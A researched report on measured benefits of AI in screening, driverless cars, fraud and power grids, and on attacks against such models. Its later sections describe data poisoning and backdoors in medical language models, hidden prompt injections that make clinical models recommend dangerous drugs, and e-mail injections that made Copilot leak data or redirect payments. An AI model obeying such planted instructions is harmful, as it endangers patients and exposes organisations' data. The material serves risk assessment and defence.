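Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the software group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355). Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years (82 versus 93). Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening or never have troubled the woman. Finding a cancer earlier probably helps, but finding one that would never have caused trouble is overdiagnosis and leads to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers the benefit genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez is more cautious because none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

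MASAI is the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The expert panel also cites two non-randomised studies in which detection was 17% and 18% higher, a smaller gain than in MASAI. Manufacturers keep changing their products. When researchers compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. It did no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

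Trials of other medical uses show that the benefit depends on the task. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 patients in which software that highlights growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so an engineer who used that score to estimate the benefit to doctors would have badly overestimated it.

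### Driverless taxis

Researchers cannot randomly assign a city's journeys to human and driverless cars, so they match them instead. The most recent peer-reviewed paper in Waymo's own series is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). It compares crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with police-reported crashes in the same areas. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes causing injury were 96% less frequent.

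An independent preprint by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The gap was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was about the same as that of human drivers.

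The 68% reduction depends on what counts as a crash. Waymo had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people report only about half of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, they answered "yes" for 25 and "maybe" for 39, and counted both groups. Counting all 372 would have put Waymo's rate 83% above the human rate, and counting only the 25 would have put it 88% below.

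Some of the reports mention police involvement, which allows a rough check of the judgement. In the whole sample, which includes other companies, police were involved in 16% of the incidents judged unreportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. If those shares also hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 82 incidents instead of 64. Waymo's rate would still be about 60% below the human rate, so the conclusion doesn't seem to depend on a few borderline cases.

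Injury crashes were 81% less frequent than with human drivers, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure. The study provides almost no evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars were in no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles.

Waymo publishes its own running comparison, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026 and showed 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. The IIHS figure is almost the same, at 81%, but it rests on a very different benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most. Both choices are defensible, but they raise the benchmark. The similar percentages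 are therefore weaker confirmation than they seem, although Waymo's injury crash rate is well below either benchmark.

These results do not apply to other driverless cars. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver. Waymo's commercial rivals usually cannot be compared with human drivers, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, but could not calculate a crash rate. Companies with good records have more reason to publish their mileage, so the available evidence probably makes the industry look safer than it is.

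### Fraud and power forecasts

The evidence on fraud is much weaker. In 2019 the card network Visa said that its AI for scoring payments helped banks prevent an estimated $25 billion of fraud a year. This is the company's own claim, and it is hard to verify because a bank that declines a payment may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

A bank that counts every blocked payment as prevented fraud can greatly overstate the benefit of its model. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and the model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will block 800 fraudulent payments and about 5,000 genuine ones. The bank would then count about seven times as many frauds as the model stopped, and would ignore the inconvenience to customers whose genuine payments were blocked. A bank can get a better estimate from a small randomised trial, in which it lets through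 a random sample of flagged payments and sees how many turn out to be fraudulent, although it loses some money to the fraud it lets through.

The US Treasury said that it prevented or recovered more than $4 billion of fraudulent and improper payments in the 2024 financial year, up from $652.7 million the year before. It attributed only $1 billion of this to machine learning, which it used to identify cheque fraud faster, and most of the rest to better screening of payments. The $1 billion is hard to interpret because cheque fraud had risen steeply since the pandemic, so investigators had more to recover with or without a model.

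Grid operators can measure benefits more cleanly because they can soon check how wrong each forecast was. In 2019 Great Britain's electricity system operator reported that a model built with the Alan Turing Institute had made its day-ahead solar forecasts 33% more accurate. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The comparison is strong if the operator ran the old and new methods on the same days, but if it compared one year with the next, a run of clear skies could account for part of the gain.

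Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of what the operator wants, which is a reliable supply at a lower cost. The operator holds spare generation mainly to cover rare, large errors. If a model reduced errors on ordinary days but still failed to predict occasional fog, average accuracy would improve, but the operator would still need almost as much spare generation.

In the same year, Google said that machine learning had raised the financial value of its wind power by roughly 20%, by forecasting output 36 hours ahead so that the company could promise deliveries to the grid in advance. The baseline was a wind farm that made no advance promises. An ordinary weather forecast would also have allowed some promises, so the 20% measures the value of forecasting in general rather than the gain from using machine learning.

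### A sepsis model that disappointed

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. Epic, a large US supplier of health-record software, sold hospitals a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop it. In its own documents, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the model scores every patient with sepsis higher than every patient without it.

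In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Sánchez points out that the study revealed a failure staff had not noticed in routine use. A doctor at the bedside can tell that one alert is wrong, but not how often the model errs across thousands of patients.

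Epic overhauled the model in 2022, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues helped to explain the original version's results. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, it was 0.53. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it scored well in tests but gave them little new information.

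### Benefits measured without an attacker

The results of the trial and the crash studies, like clean accuracy, describe normal operation. The MASAI figures do not show how many cancers radiologists would miss if someone tampered with the images. Fraud figures are a partial exception because criminals try to get past the model every day, but a total for prevented fraud counts only the attempts that failed.

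In a screening program that used software as MASAI did, an attacker who lowered a mammogram's score from 10 to 9 would remove both the warning and the second radiologist. The remaining radiologist might still see a cancer, but probably less often than one who had never used the software. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, and an attacker could choose more convincing ones.

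Switching the software off may not restore the old level of performance either. Sánchez reviews a before-and-after study of doctors who had begun using AI routinely in colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterward when they worked without it. Other changes over the same months could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, results from the control-group radiologists in a trial like MASAI would overstate how well a hospital would perform after an attack, because those radiologists had not spent years relying on the software.

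## Laboratory attacks on models built for these sectors

In a laboratory attack, researchers assume the attacker already has some access to the model or its data, and they measure how often the attack makes the model fail. The success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers knew about the model, how much they altered its input or training data, and whether a person would have noticed the changes. Researchers usually train the target model themselves on public data, so the results apply to that type of model and only loosely to the one used in a particular hospital or control room.

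### Diagnostic images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues trained three neural networks, one each to recognise diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of skin. The networks classified 91%, 95% and 88% of unaltered images correctly, respectively. The researchers then altered each test image to cause a wrong answer, changing no pixel value by more than 0.02 (2% of the full range, if the values run from 0 to 1). Attacks that used full knowledge of the network reduced accuracy to 0% on all three tasks.

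They also tried a weaker attacker, who cannot see the target model and prepares the images on a separately trained network. Accuracy fell to 0.01% on the retinal images, 15% on the X-rays and 38% on the skin images. But this attacker still had a big advantage, because the separate network had the same architecture as the target. In 2021 Bortsova and colleagues found that such transferred attacks on eye, X-ray and tissue images worked considerably less well when the attacker's network was trained on different images, and worse still when its architecture also differed. An outsider attacking a real hospital's model would therefore probably do worse than the weaker attacker in the 2018 study.

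Finlayson and colleagues judged the changes imperceptible themselves and did not show the images to doctors. A second version of the attack used a visible patch that works on any image, and it cut accuracy below 10% even for the weaker attacker. A patch cut from a real diseased or healthy image left accuracy between 68% and 92%, so the attack does not work merely by covering part of the picture. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked the same three kinds of image. They found medical networks easier to fool than networks for everyday photographs, but the altered medical images were also easier for software to detect.

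Finlayson and colleagues propose billing fraud as the motive. Suppose an insurer pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms the diagnosis. A dermatologist who earns a fee for each operation could alter pictures of harmless moles before submitting them. The dermatologist wouldn't need to break into anything, because the clinic takes the pictures. If the dermatologist chose borderline cases, on which experts disagree, a human reviewer would find it very hard to prove that anything was wrong. Submitting a picture of another patient's melanoma would be simpler, but medical images are nearly as individual as fingerprints, and an insurer could compare the picture with the patient's earlier ones. The scenario was hypothetical. The paper's example of a real fraud, by a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, didn't involve a model.

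In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested a different kind of tampering, meant to fool the doctor as well. They trained a network on public CT scans to add or remove a lung tumour by redrawing a small block of the scan to fit the surrounding tissue. Three radiologists then read 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with an added tumour, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with a tumour removed. They made one mistake in 60 readings of untouched scans.

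A screening model that had won a $1 million competition was tested on the same scans. It was wrong on all 30 scans with added tumours and on 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. The paper describes the model as completely fooled, but its detailed results do not quite support that.

The radiologists then read 20 more scans after learning about the attack. The paper gives two sets of figures for how often the attack still worked, 60% and 70% for added tumours and 87% and 90% for removed ones. The figures are imprecise because there were only five scans of each kind, but a warning seems to help mainly against added tumours. The warned radiologists also suspected genuine tumours of being fake.

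An attacker of this kind needs access to scans on their way from the scanner to the radiologist, but no knowledge of the screening model. In a covert test with a device connected to a working CT scanner, Mirsky and colleagues showed that one hospital's network allowed this access. Making the model more robust would not help much, because a model that reports a realistic forged tumour is reading the image correctly. If doctors suspect cancer because of a forged tumour, they will usually take a tissue sample before a major operation, and the sample would show no tumour. But a patient whose tumour has been removed from the scan may get no further test until the next screening or the first symptoms.

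### Clinical language models

The training text of a language model is too large for anyone to read, and much of it comes from the open web. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection that developers use for training. In one test they replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or fragments of words), one million of 100 billion, with misinformation about vaccines. They needed 2,000 fake articles, which cost about $5 to generate. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

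The effect is modest for a model that a hospital might use, but a buyer who relied on benchmark scores would miss it. The attacker knows nothing about the model and only has to publish text where developers will collect it. However, Alber and colleagues show in their supplement that most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed, a database of research papers, where planting an article is harder than on an ordinary website.

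Later work suggests that the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their percentage of the training data. In October 2025 Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a simple backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more text. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a chosen phrase. Teaching a model a convincing falsehood about a drug may take more documents.

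An attacker who can edit a finished model can change its weights directly instead of waiting for the next round of training. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The altered model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. The attack requires full access to the parameters, which an outsider would have only if the model were openly published. The outsider would also need to persuade a hospital to install the altered copy.

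Tools already in use are probably easier to attack through the text the model reads while working than through its training. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that instructions hidden in a retrieved web page or a clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, studied a related case in which the attacker alters a part of the prompt that the user cannot see. An earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, used 1,200 patient notes and three tasks. With the altered prompt, GPT-4 suggested a dangerous drug combination in 81% of cases, up from 0.5%, and its rate of recommending a vaccine fell from 74% to 2%.

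These very high rates are less surprising given that a language model is supposed to follow its operator's prompt, and the attacker here had taken the operator's place. A software supplier or an insider who maintains the hospital's prompts could do that, but a patient could not. Pharmacists and automatic interaction checks would stop some of the dangerous prescriptions. The study also produced advice to order unnecessary scans, which is less likely to be caught by such a check. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmful examples, and a poisoned GPT-4o kept similar benchmark scores, as did the models of Alber and colleagues.

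In a study published in December 2025, Ro Woon Lee and colleagues tested injection into the conversation itself. In 108 simulated conversations between a patient and a commercial language model, hidden instructions led the model to give the attacker's chosen advice 102 times. In the most dangerous scenarios, such as recommending thalidomide during pregnancy, the instructions worked 33 times out of 36. The main experiment used small, inexpensive models that their makers have since replaced. The attacks also mostly worked in a follow-up on larger models, but that test was too small to give a reliable rate.

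Attackers can also hide the text in an image. Clusmann and colleagues (2025) ran 594 attacks on four models that process both images and text, and found all four vulnerable. Some of the instructions were written into medical images so faintly that a person would probably not see them, but the model would still read them.

### Power grids

Electricity demand depends on the weather, so utilities forecast it using outside weather data, which attackers can alter. In 2019 Chen, Tan and Zhang attacked a demand forecasting model by changing only the temperatures it received from an online weather service. They did not need to know the model or the grid. In simulation, they could push the forecast up or down, raising costs or forcing the operator to cut off customers.

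*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer forecasting models that borrow methods from language models. The attacker controls some smart meters and can query the forecaster, but cannot see its parameters. The paper measures each distortion by its squared size relative to the variation in the clean series. The first attack method moved the forecasts by 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations of the clean forecast on two of the three data sets.

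This method changed the meter readings by about 1.6 standard deviations, though the paper describes the changes as small. The forecasts therefore moved less than the readings did, relative to the variation in each. A second method, which made changes twice as large, moved one model's forecasts by about one standard deviation and the other's by two or three. Someone who graphed a single customer's readings would probably notice changes of this size. On the third data set, the distortions run into the thousands, probably because some customers' use barely varies and the measure divides by that variation.

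An attack on grid measurements has to pass a test based on physics, which an altered photograph does not. The control centre receives readings z of power flows and other quantities, and estimates the state x of the grid from

z = Hx + e

where H depends on the layout of the grid and e is measurement error. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and raises an alarm if the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is too large. If a line has a meter at each end and an attacker changes only one reading, the two disagree and the residual grows. An attacker who knows H can avoid this by adding Hc to the readings, for any chosen c. The readings then fit a grid in the state x + c, so the estimate shifts by c and the residual stays the same.

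Engineers have built learned detectors to catch these consistent false measurements. To fool such a detector as well, the attacker must add a further change δ, and unless δ also has the form Hc, part of it shows up in the residual. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) compares the same simple attack method on photographs and on grid data. On photographs, the success rate climbs quickly while the picture hardly changes, but on grid data the residual crosses the alarm threshold before the attack fools the detector often enough to be useful.

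Researchers have since designed attacks that pass both checks, but these usually change the original false data, so the more reliably an attack evades the detector, the less of its intended physical effect remains. This is a good reason not to apply success rates from medical images to power grids.

In *HKD-ACPA*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector that identifies which power lines someone has damaged. Their attacker records some of the detector's outputs and measurements from the surrounding area, then uses them to train a substitute, without ever querying the detector or knowing its design. The substitute agrees with the detector on 88% or 89% of decisions. The attacker then changes up to nine readings by up to 25% each. The attack succeeded in 74% of cases on a standard simulated grid with 30 nodes and in 46% on one with 118 nodes. Random changes within the same limits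 succeeded in about 25% of cases on both.

An attack counted as a success if the detector had located every damaged line before the false data was added and missed at least one afterwards. The detector was unreliable even without the false data, locating every damaged line in only 258 of 1,000 cases on the small grid and 408 on the large one. With the false data, the average share of damaged lines that it missed rose from 30% to 44% on the small grid and from 25% to 33% on the large one. The false alarms may matter more, because the share of intact lines that it flagged on the small grid rose from 5% to 50%. An operator would know that something was wrong but could send the repair crew to the wrong place.

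The attacker needs modest knowledge but exceptional access to the grid, because they must damage power lines, block readings from the surrounding area and alter readings from neighbouring nodes, all within one monitoring cycle. Ren and colleagues count only whether the attack fooled the learned detector. They suggest checks against the power-flow equations as a countermeasure, so the attack might do worse at a control centre that already had such checks.

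### Water plants

Detectors in industrial plants often work by reconstruction. A network learns to compress the normal readings of all sensors and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar combinations badly, so a large error sets off an alarm. If an intruder overfills a tank and holds its level reading steady to hide this, the detector may still raise an alarm, because it has learned that the level rises when water flows in. The intruder would also have to falsify the flow reading, and perhaps others.

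Erba and colleagues (2020) measured how many readings an attacker must falsify to evade an attack detector, using data from small working replicas of water systems built for security experiments. Replaying old normal readings caused more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the signals, although engineers had assumed it was a strong attack. On data from a water distribution system, better-chosen changes to 4 of 82 sensors reduced the detector's recall, the share of attack readings it flags, from 0.68 to 0.12.

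One attacker could consult the detector while adjusting the readings. Another had only recorded data from the plant and trained a network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones, which worked against several types of detector. Both attacks were also run in real time on a physical test plant. The altered readings are meant to hide a problem, so they would look normal to an operator at a screen, but someone walking past an overflowing tank would notice it.

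Plants also have fixed rules, such as that a pump must not run when its valve is shut. Jia and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that satisfies such rules while fooling the learned detector, and on two water test plants it lowered the detectors' accuracy by more than 50% on average. Simple rules therefore do not stop a careful attacker, although the residual check on the grid does stop a careless one. In 2022 Erba and Tippenhauer tested six detectors with generic concealment methods that required no knowledge of the plant or the detector. For every detector, at least one method did better than the earlier, more specialised attacks. This weakens the idea that only an expert with a copy of the model could hide from it.

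### Fraud and credit models

A loan application is harder to alter convincingly than a photograph, because its entries depend on each other. A loan of £12,000 over 48 months at 6% a year has a monthly payment of about £282. An attack that treats the entries as independent might change only the payment, lowering it to £270, and a simple check would reject the form. An applicant can instead extend the term to 60 months, which lowers the payment to £232.

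Ghamizi and colleagues (2020) attacked the credit-scoring system of a major bank. Standard methods produced many adversarial examples, but all of them broke a rule of the domain, so none could have occurred in practice. The researchers then wrote a method that searched for the largest overdraft within those rules, and it found thousands of valid examples. Retraining the bank's model on these examples stopped the attack, though an adaptive attack might still succeed. In 2024 Simonetto and colleagues published a faster attack that also follows domain rules and tested it on data that included consumer loans. Such rules seem to protect a model against methods designed for images, but much less against an attacker who takes the rules into account.

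Cartella and colleagues (2021) adapted existing attacks to fraud detection. Many banks have staff who review suspicious payments, so the researchers made the attacks favor changes to fields that a reviewer is less likely to look at. They report a perfect success rate on test data, and also applied the method to a fraud detector in production. The attacker has to try many variations and observe the model's answers. A merchant who submits thousands of payments, or an employee with access to a test copy of the model, might be able to do this.

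### Aerial images

In 2020 Adhikari and colleagues designed patterned patches to lay on top of military aircraft, to hide them from a detector running on drone footage but not from people. A patch could conceal the whole aircraft from the detector while covering only a small part of it. The researchers added the patches to existing images digitally and knew the detector they were attacking, which made the task easier.

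Du and colleagues (2022) printed their patches, put them on or next to cars and photographed them from above. The patches made the detector considerably less effective despite the effects of light, weather and distance. In the same year, Lian and colleagues reported that their patches reduced average precision, a standard measure of detection, by up to 88% for a detector they knew and 85% for one they did not. These are their best results, not typical ones, but the small gap between the two detectors suggests that keeping a detector secret may be a poor defence.

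Anyone who looks at the image will see the brightly patterned patch on the aircraft, and an analyst may find it more suspicious than the aircraft alone. But analysts use such detectors because they have too many images to look at. If they open only the images in which the software has marked something, nobody will see the patch.

### What the attacker needs

The table compares one or two experiments from each sector. The fourth column is an interpretation.

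| Experiment | Knowledge of the model | What the attacker must reach | Who might manage it | Would a person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues: altered diagnostic images | Everything, or the architecture | The image before the model reads it | The clinic that takes the image | Probably not, in the researchers' own judgement |
| Mirsky and colleagues: forged CT scans | None | Scans on the hospital's network | An intruder or an insider | Radiologists rarely did |
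| Alber and colleagues: poisoned training text | None | Web text that developers collect | Anyone who can publish online | Not from benchmark scores |
| Yang and colleagues: altered prompts | None | The hidden part of the prompt | A supplier or an insider | Only by checking the advice |
| Shi and colleagues: demand forecasts | Answers to queries | Smart meters and the forecaster | An intruder at the utility | Possibly, as the changes are large |
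| Ren and colleagues: damaged power lines | Past outputs | Power lines and the readings around them | Probably only a state | Yes, but perhaps in the wrong place |
| Erba and colleagues: water plants | Access to the detector, or only plant data | A few sensor signals | An intruder in the plant's network | Not on the screen |
| Ghamizi and colleagues: credit scoring | The model's scores and the bank's rules | Entries in an application | An insider working with an applicant | Probably not, as the entries obey the rules |
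| Adhikari and colleagues: aerial patches | Everything | The surface of their own aircraft | An opposing force with a similar detector | Yes, if anyone looks |

Some attacks require full knowledge of the model, including those that reduce accuracy on diagnostic images to 0% and those that edit a language model's weights. An attack that passes both checks on the power grid also requires detailed knowledge of the grid. Several others require no knowledge of the model, but most of those need deep access to something else, such as a hospital's network or the operator's prompt. A person with that access could often do harm without machine learning, for instance by deleting the scans. Attacks that need no break-in are perhaps more worrying, since a clinic already controls its own images, an army can paint its own vehicles, and anybody can publish a web page.

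These experiments establish that the weakness exists in every sector where researchers have looked for it. Estimating the harm requires three more numbers. If N is the number of attempts in a year, a the share that gain the necessary access, s the share of those that fool the model, and h the share of those that no other safeguard stops, then

harmful events per year = N × a × s × h

and a laboratory measures only s. Take an attack with s = 0.9. Suppose, with invented figures, that an organisation can say only that between 0.01 and 10 attackers a year gain access, and that between 1% and 50% of the model's errors get past everyone else. The answer then lies anywhere between 0.00009 and 4.5 harmful events a year. If s were only 0.45, both ends of the range would halve, which hardly matters next to the other uncertainties.

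The numbers also depend on each other. In breast screening, for example, a falsely lowered score can remove the second radiologist's review, so s and h are high in the same cases. Researchers may overstate s because failed attacks are harder to publish.

Cheaper expertise could raise N, the number of attempts. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a small clinical prediction model, patient data and a written description of four standard tests, including evasion and membership inference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 wrote the code and completed all 18 of their runs correctly, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. Eniolade meant this to help hospitals that lack specialists to test their models, but the same skill would be useful to an attacker. An attacker would still have to obtain the model and patient data that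 the agents were given.

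## Tests on commercial products and recorded attacks

To estimate the harm a laboratory attack could cause, an engineer needs to know whether it works on a finished product and whether anyone is trying it. Researchers have tested a small number of products. Evidence about real attempts comes from incident records, which are much less complete than the product tests.

### Cars that read traffic signs

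Many new cars use a camera and a model to recognise traffic signs and show the current speed limit or an approaching stop sign on the dashboard. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered signs that consistently fooled one such system in real driving, and presented this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. A result from one system may not apply to other systems. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four recent cars from popular brands.

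Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from the model. In earlier studies, all three had worked on models the attacker had not seen. Nobody had published the code, so they rebuilt the attacks and designed the stickers using two publicly available detectors. They drove the cars past the stickered signs on the roof of a car park. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read a 25 mph limit (one could read both), which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

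In 28 of the 30 tests, the attack failed on all three runs, and in the other two it worked every time. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attacks also ranked differently than in those papers. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never worked on any car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, hid the stop sign from one car on every run. Both successes were against that car, and neither attack could hide a speed limit sign from it.

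With only three runs, an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing every time, so some of the 28 may not be complete failures. The low test speed also favoured the cars, because the stickers had to fool the camera for the whole approach. At 5 mph, the limit on that roof, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, but tested only one model from each of four.

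Three of the four cars also had a kind of memory that academic tests ignore. Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The car still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must succeed at every moment of the approach, because a single glimpse is enough. Suppose the car has m separate chances to recognise a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability x. If the chances are independent,

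probability of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

probability of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack works in half of video frames (x = 0.5), then over five frames (m = 5) it hides a real sign 3% of the time and makes the system detect a fake one 97% of the time. A test that averages success over frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues recalculated older attacks in this way, using normal driving speeds. For hiding attacks on six models the attacker had not seen, the average success rate fell from 39% to 13%. One method for planting fake stop signs reached 64% under the same conditions. The memory that keeps a car from missing a sign therefore also makes it easier to plant a fake one, although Wang and colleagues did not test this on the four cars.

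The formula probably exaggerates the effect because the chances are not independent. A sticker that fools a model at 20 metres is likely to fool it at 15 metres too. Memory also cannot explain which cars resisted, since the only car without it withstood all six attacks and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The success rate was more likely low because the researchers did not know the models inside the cars. The same lack of knowledge weakened the laboratory attacks on medical images.

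Other sources of information, such as a map of speed limits, could weaken an attack further. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested use anything but the camera, and no map could have listed the test signs, which stood on a roof for an afternoon. The study therefore does not show how much extra sensors help. Its results do not carry over to driverless taxis, which combine cameras with radar, laser scanners and detailed maps. An ordinary car also has a driver, who can read a stop sign with stickers on it.

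### Software that attackers can practise on

Security software has done worse than the cars. In July 2019, researchers at the company Skylight Cyber found that adding a certain string of text to the end of a malicious file made Cylance's malware detector accept the file. They took the text from a computer game whose files the detector was strongly biased towards accepting, and it worked on more than 80% of a sample of 384 malicious files. Text added to the end of a program does not change what the program does, so the malware still ran. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the case in *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue of attacks on AI that it maintains.

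Cylance's detector ran on the customer's own computer, so anybody with a copy could take it apart and see how it scored files. Keeping a model on the company's servers prevents this only if its outputs also stay hidden. In the same year, researchers at Silent Break Security copied the model behind Proofpoint's e-mail filter, which wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. They trained their copy on those scores and used it to write malicious e-mails that the real filter let through.

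A full product can also give an attack more reach than the model alone would. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant built on a language model, reads incoming mail and can search a company's files. In 2024 researchers at Zenity, a security company, sent an e-mail that led Copilot to give the attacker's bank details to an employee who was looking up a supplier's account for a transfer. In 2025 Aim Labs found that a single e-mail could make Copilot send out confidential data even if the recipient never opened the message. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and MITRE reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

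### What the incident records contain

MITRE labels each of its case studies as either an incident or an exercise, usually one run by researchers. Of the first 64, only 18 are incidents, and none took place in a hospital, a power grid or a vehicle. In about half of the 18, someone tried to fool, poison or copy a model, or to get round its restrictions. The others relied on things like stolen passwords, badly configured servers and malicious software packages, which work just as well against organisations that have no models.

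The largest fraud in the catalogue began in China in 2018. Two men bought photographs and personal details on the black market and used them to pass a government-run identity service's face recognition check. The check required signs of life, so they animated the faces to nod, blink and open their mouths, according to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*. They then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. Shanghai authorities said in January 2021 that they had prosecuted the pair, so the case itself is well confirmed.

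It is unclear how much the men made. MITRE says they collected $77 million, but South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives $76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices. Fake invoices normally sell for much less than their face value, so the men may have made only a fraction of this. The attack relied on the model accepting an animated photograph as a living person. It also needed ordinary software to replace the live picture from the phone's camera with a prepared video.

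VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see which security products flag it, and security companies learn from the results. Around 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed unusually many reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn a single file into many variants and had uploaded them within a short time. Some of the variants would not run but were still labeled ransomware. A detector trained on them could learn to associate ransomware with harmless features.

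MITRE calls this poisoning, but it names only McAfee as a source and links to no public report. Nobody has said whether any detector became less accurate. The motive is also a guess, because a criminal testing which variants got past the scanners might have uploaded similar files.

In 2020 and 2021 a man claimed unemployment benefits in California under stolen identities and received at least $3.4 million. To pass the checks of ID.me, an identity verification company, he put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences and then took selfies in the same wigs. It is unclear whether a model failed, because the system correctly matched two photographs of the same man, and the error was in accepting the forged licence. A court later sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud, so the facts are better established than in most entries.

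More recent attacks on AI have mostly affected software companies. The table includes four cases from 2025 and 2026, all from MITRE, and only the Skynet malware targeted a mission-critical field, cyber defence.

| Case | Who confirmed it | What was lost | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet, a malware prototype containing a prompt injection (June 2025) | Check Point Research, which found the file | Nothing known; the injection did not work on the models Check Point tried | The model, unsuccessfully |
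| Amazon Q, a coding assistant (July 2025) | Amazon | Nothing, because a syntax error stopped the planted code | Ordinary software: an access token with too many permissions let an outsider plant a prompt to delete files |
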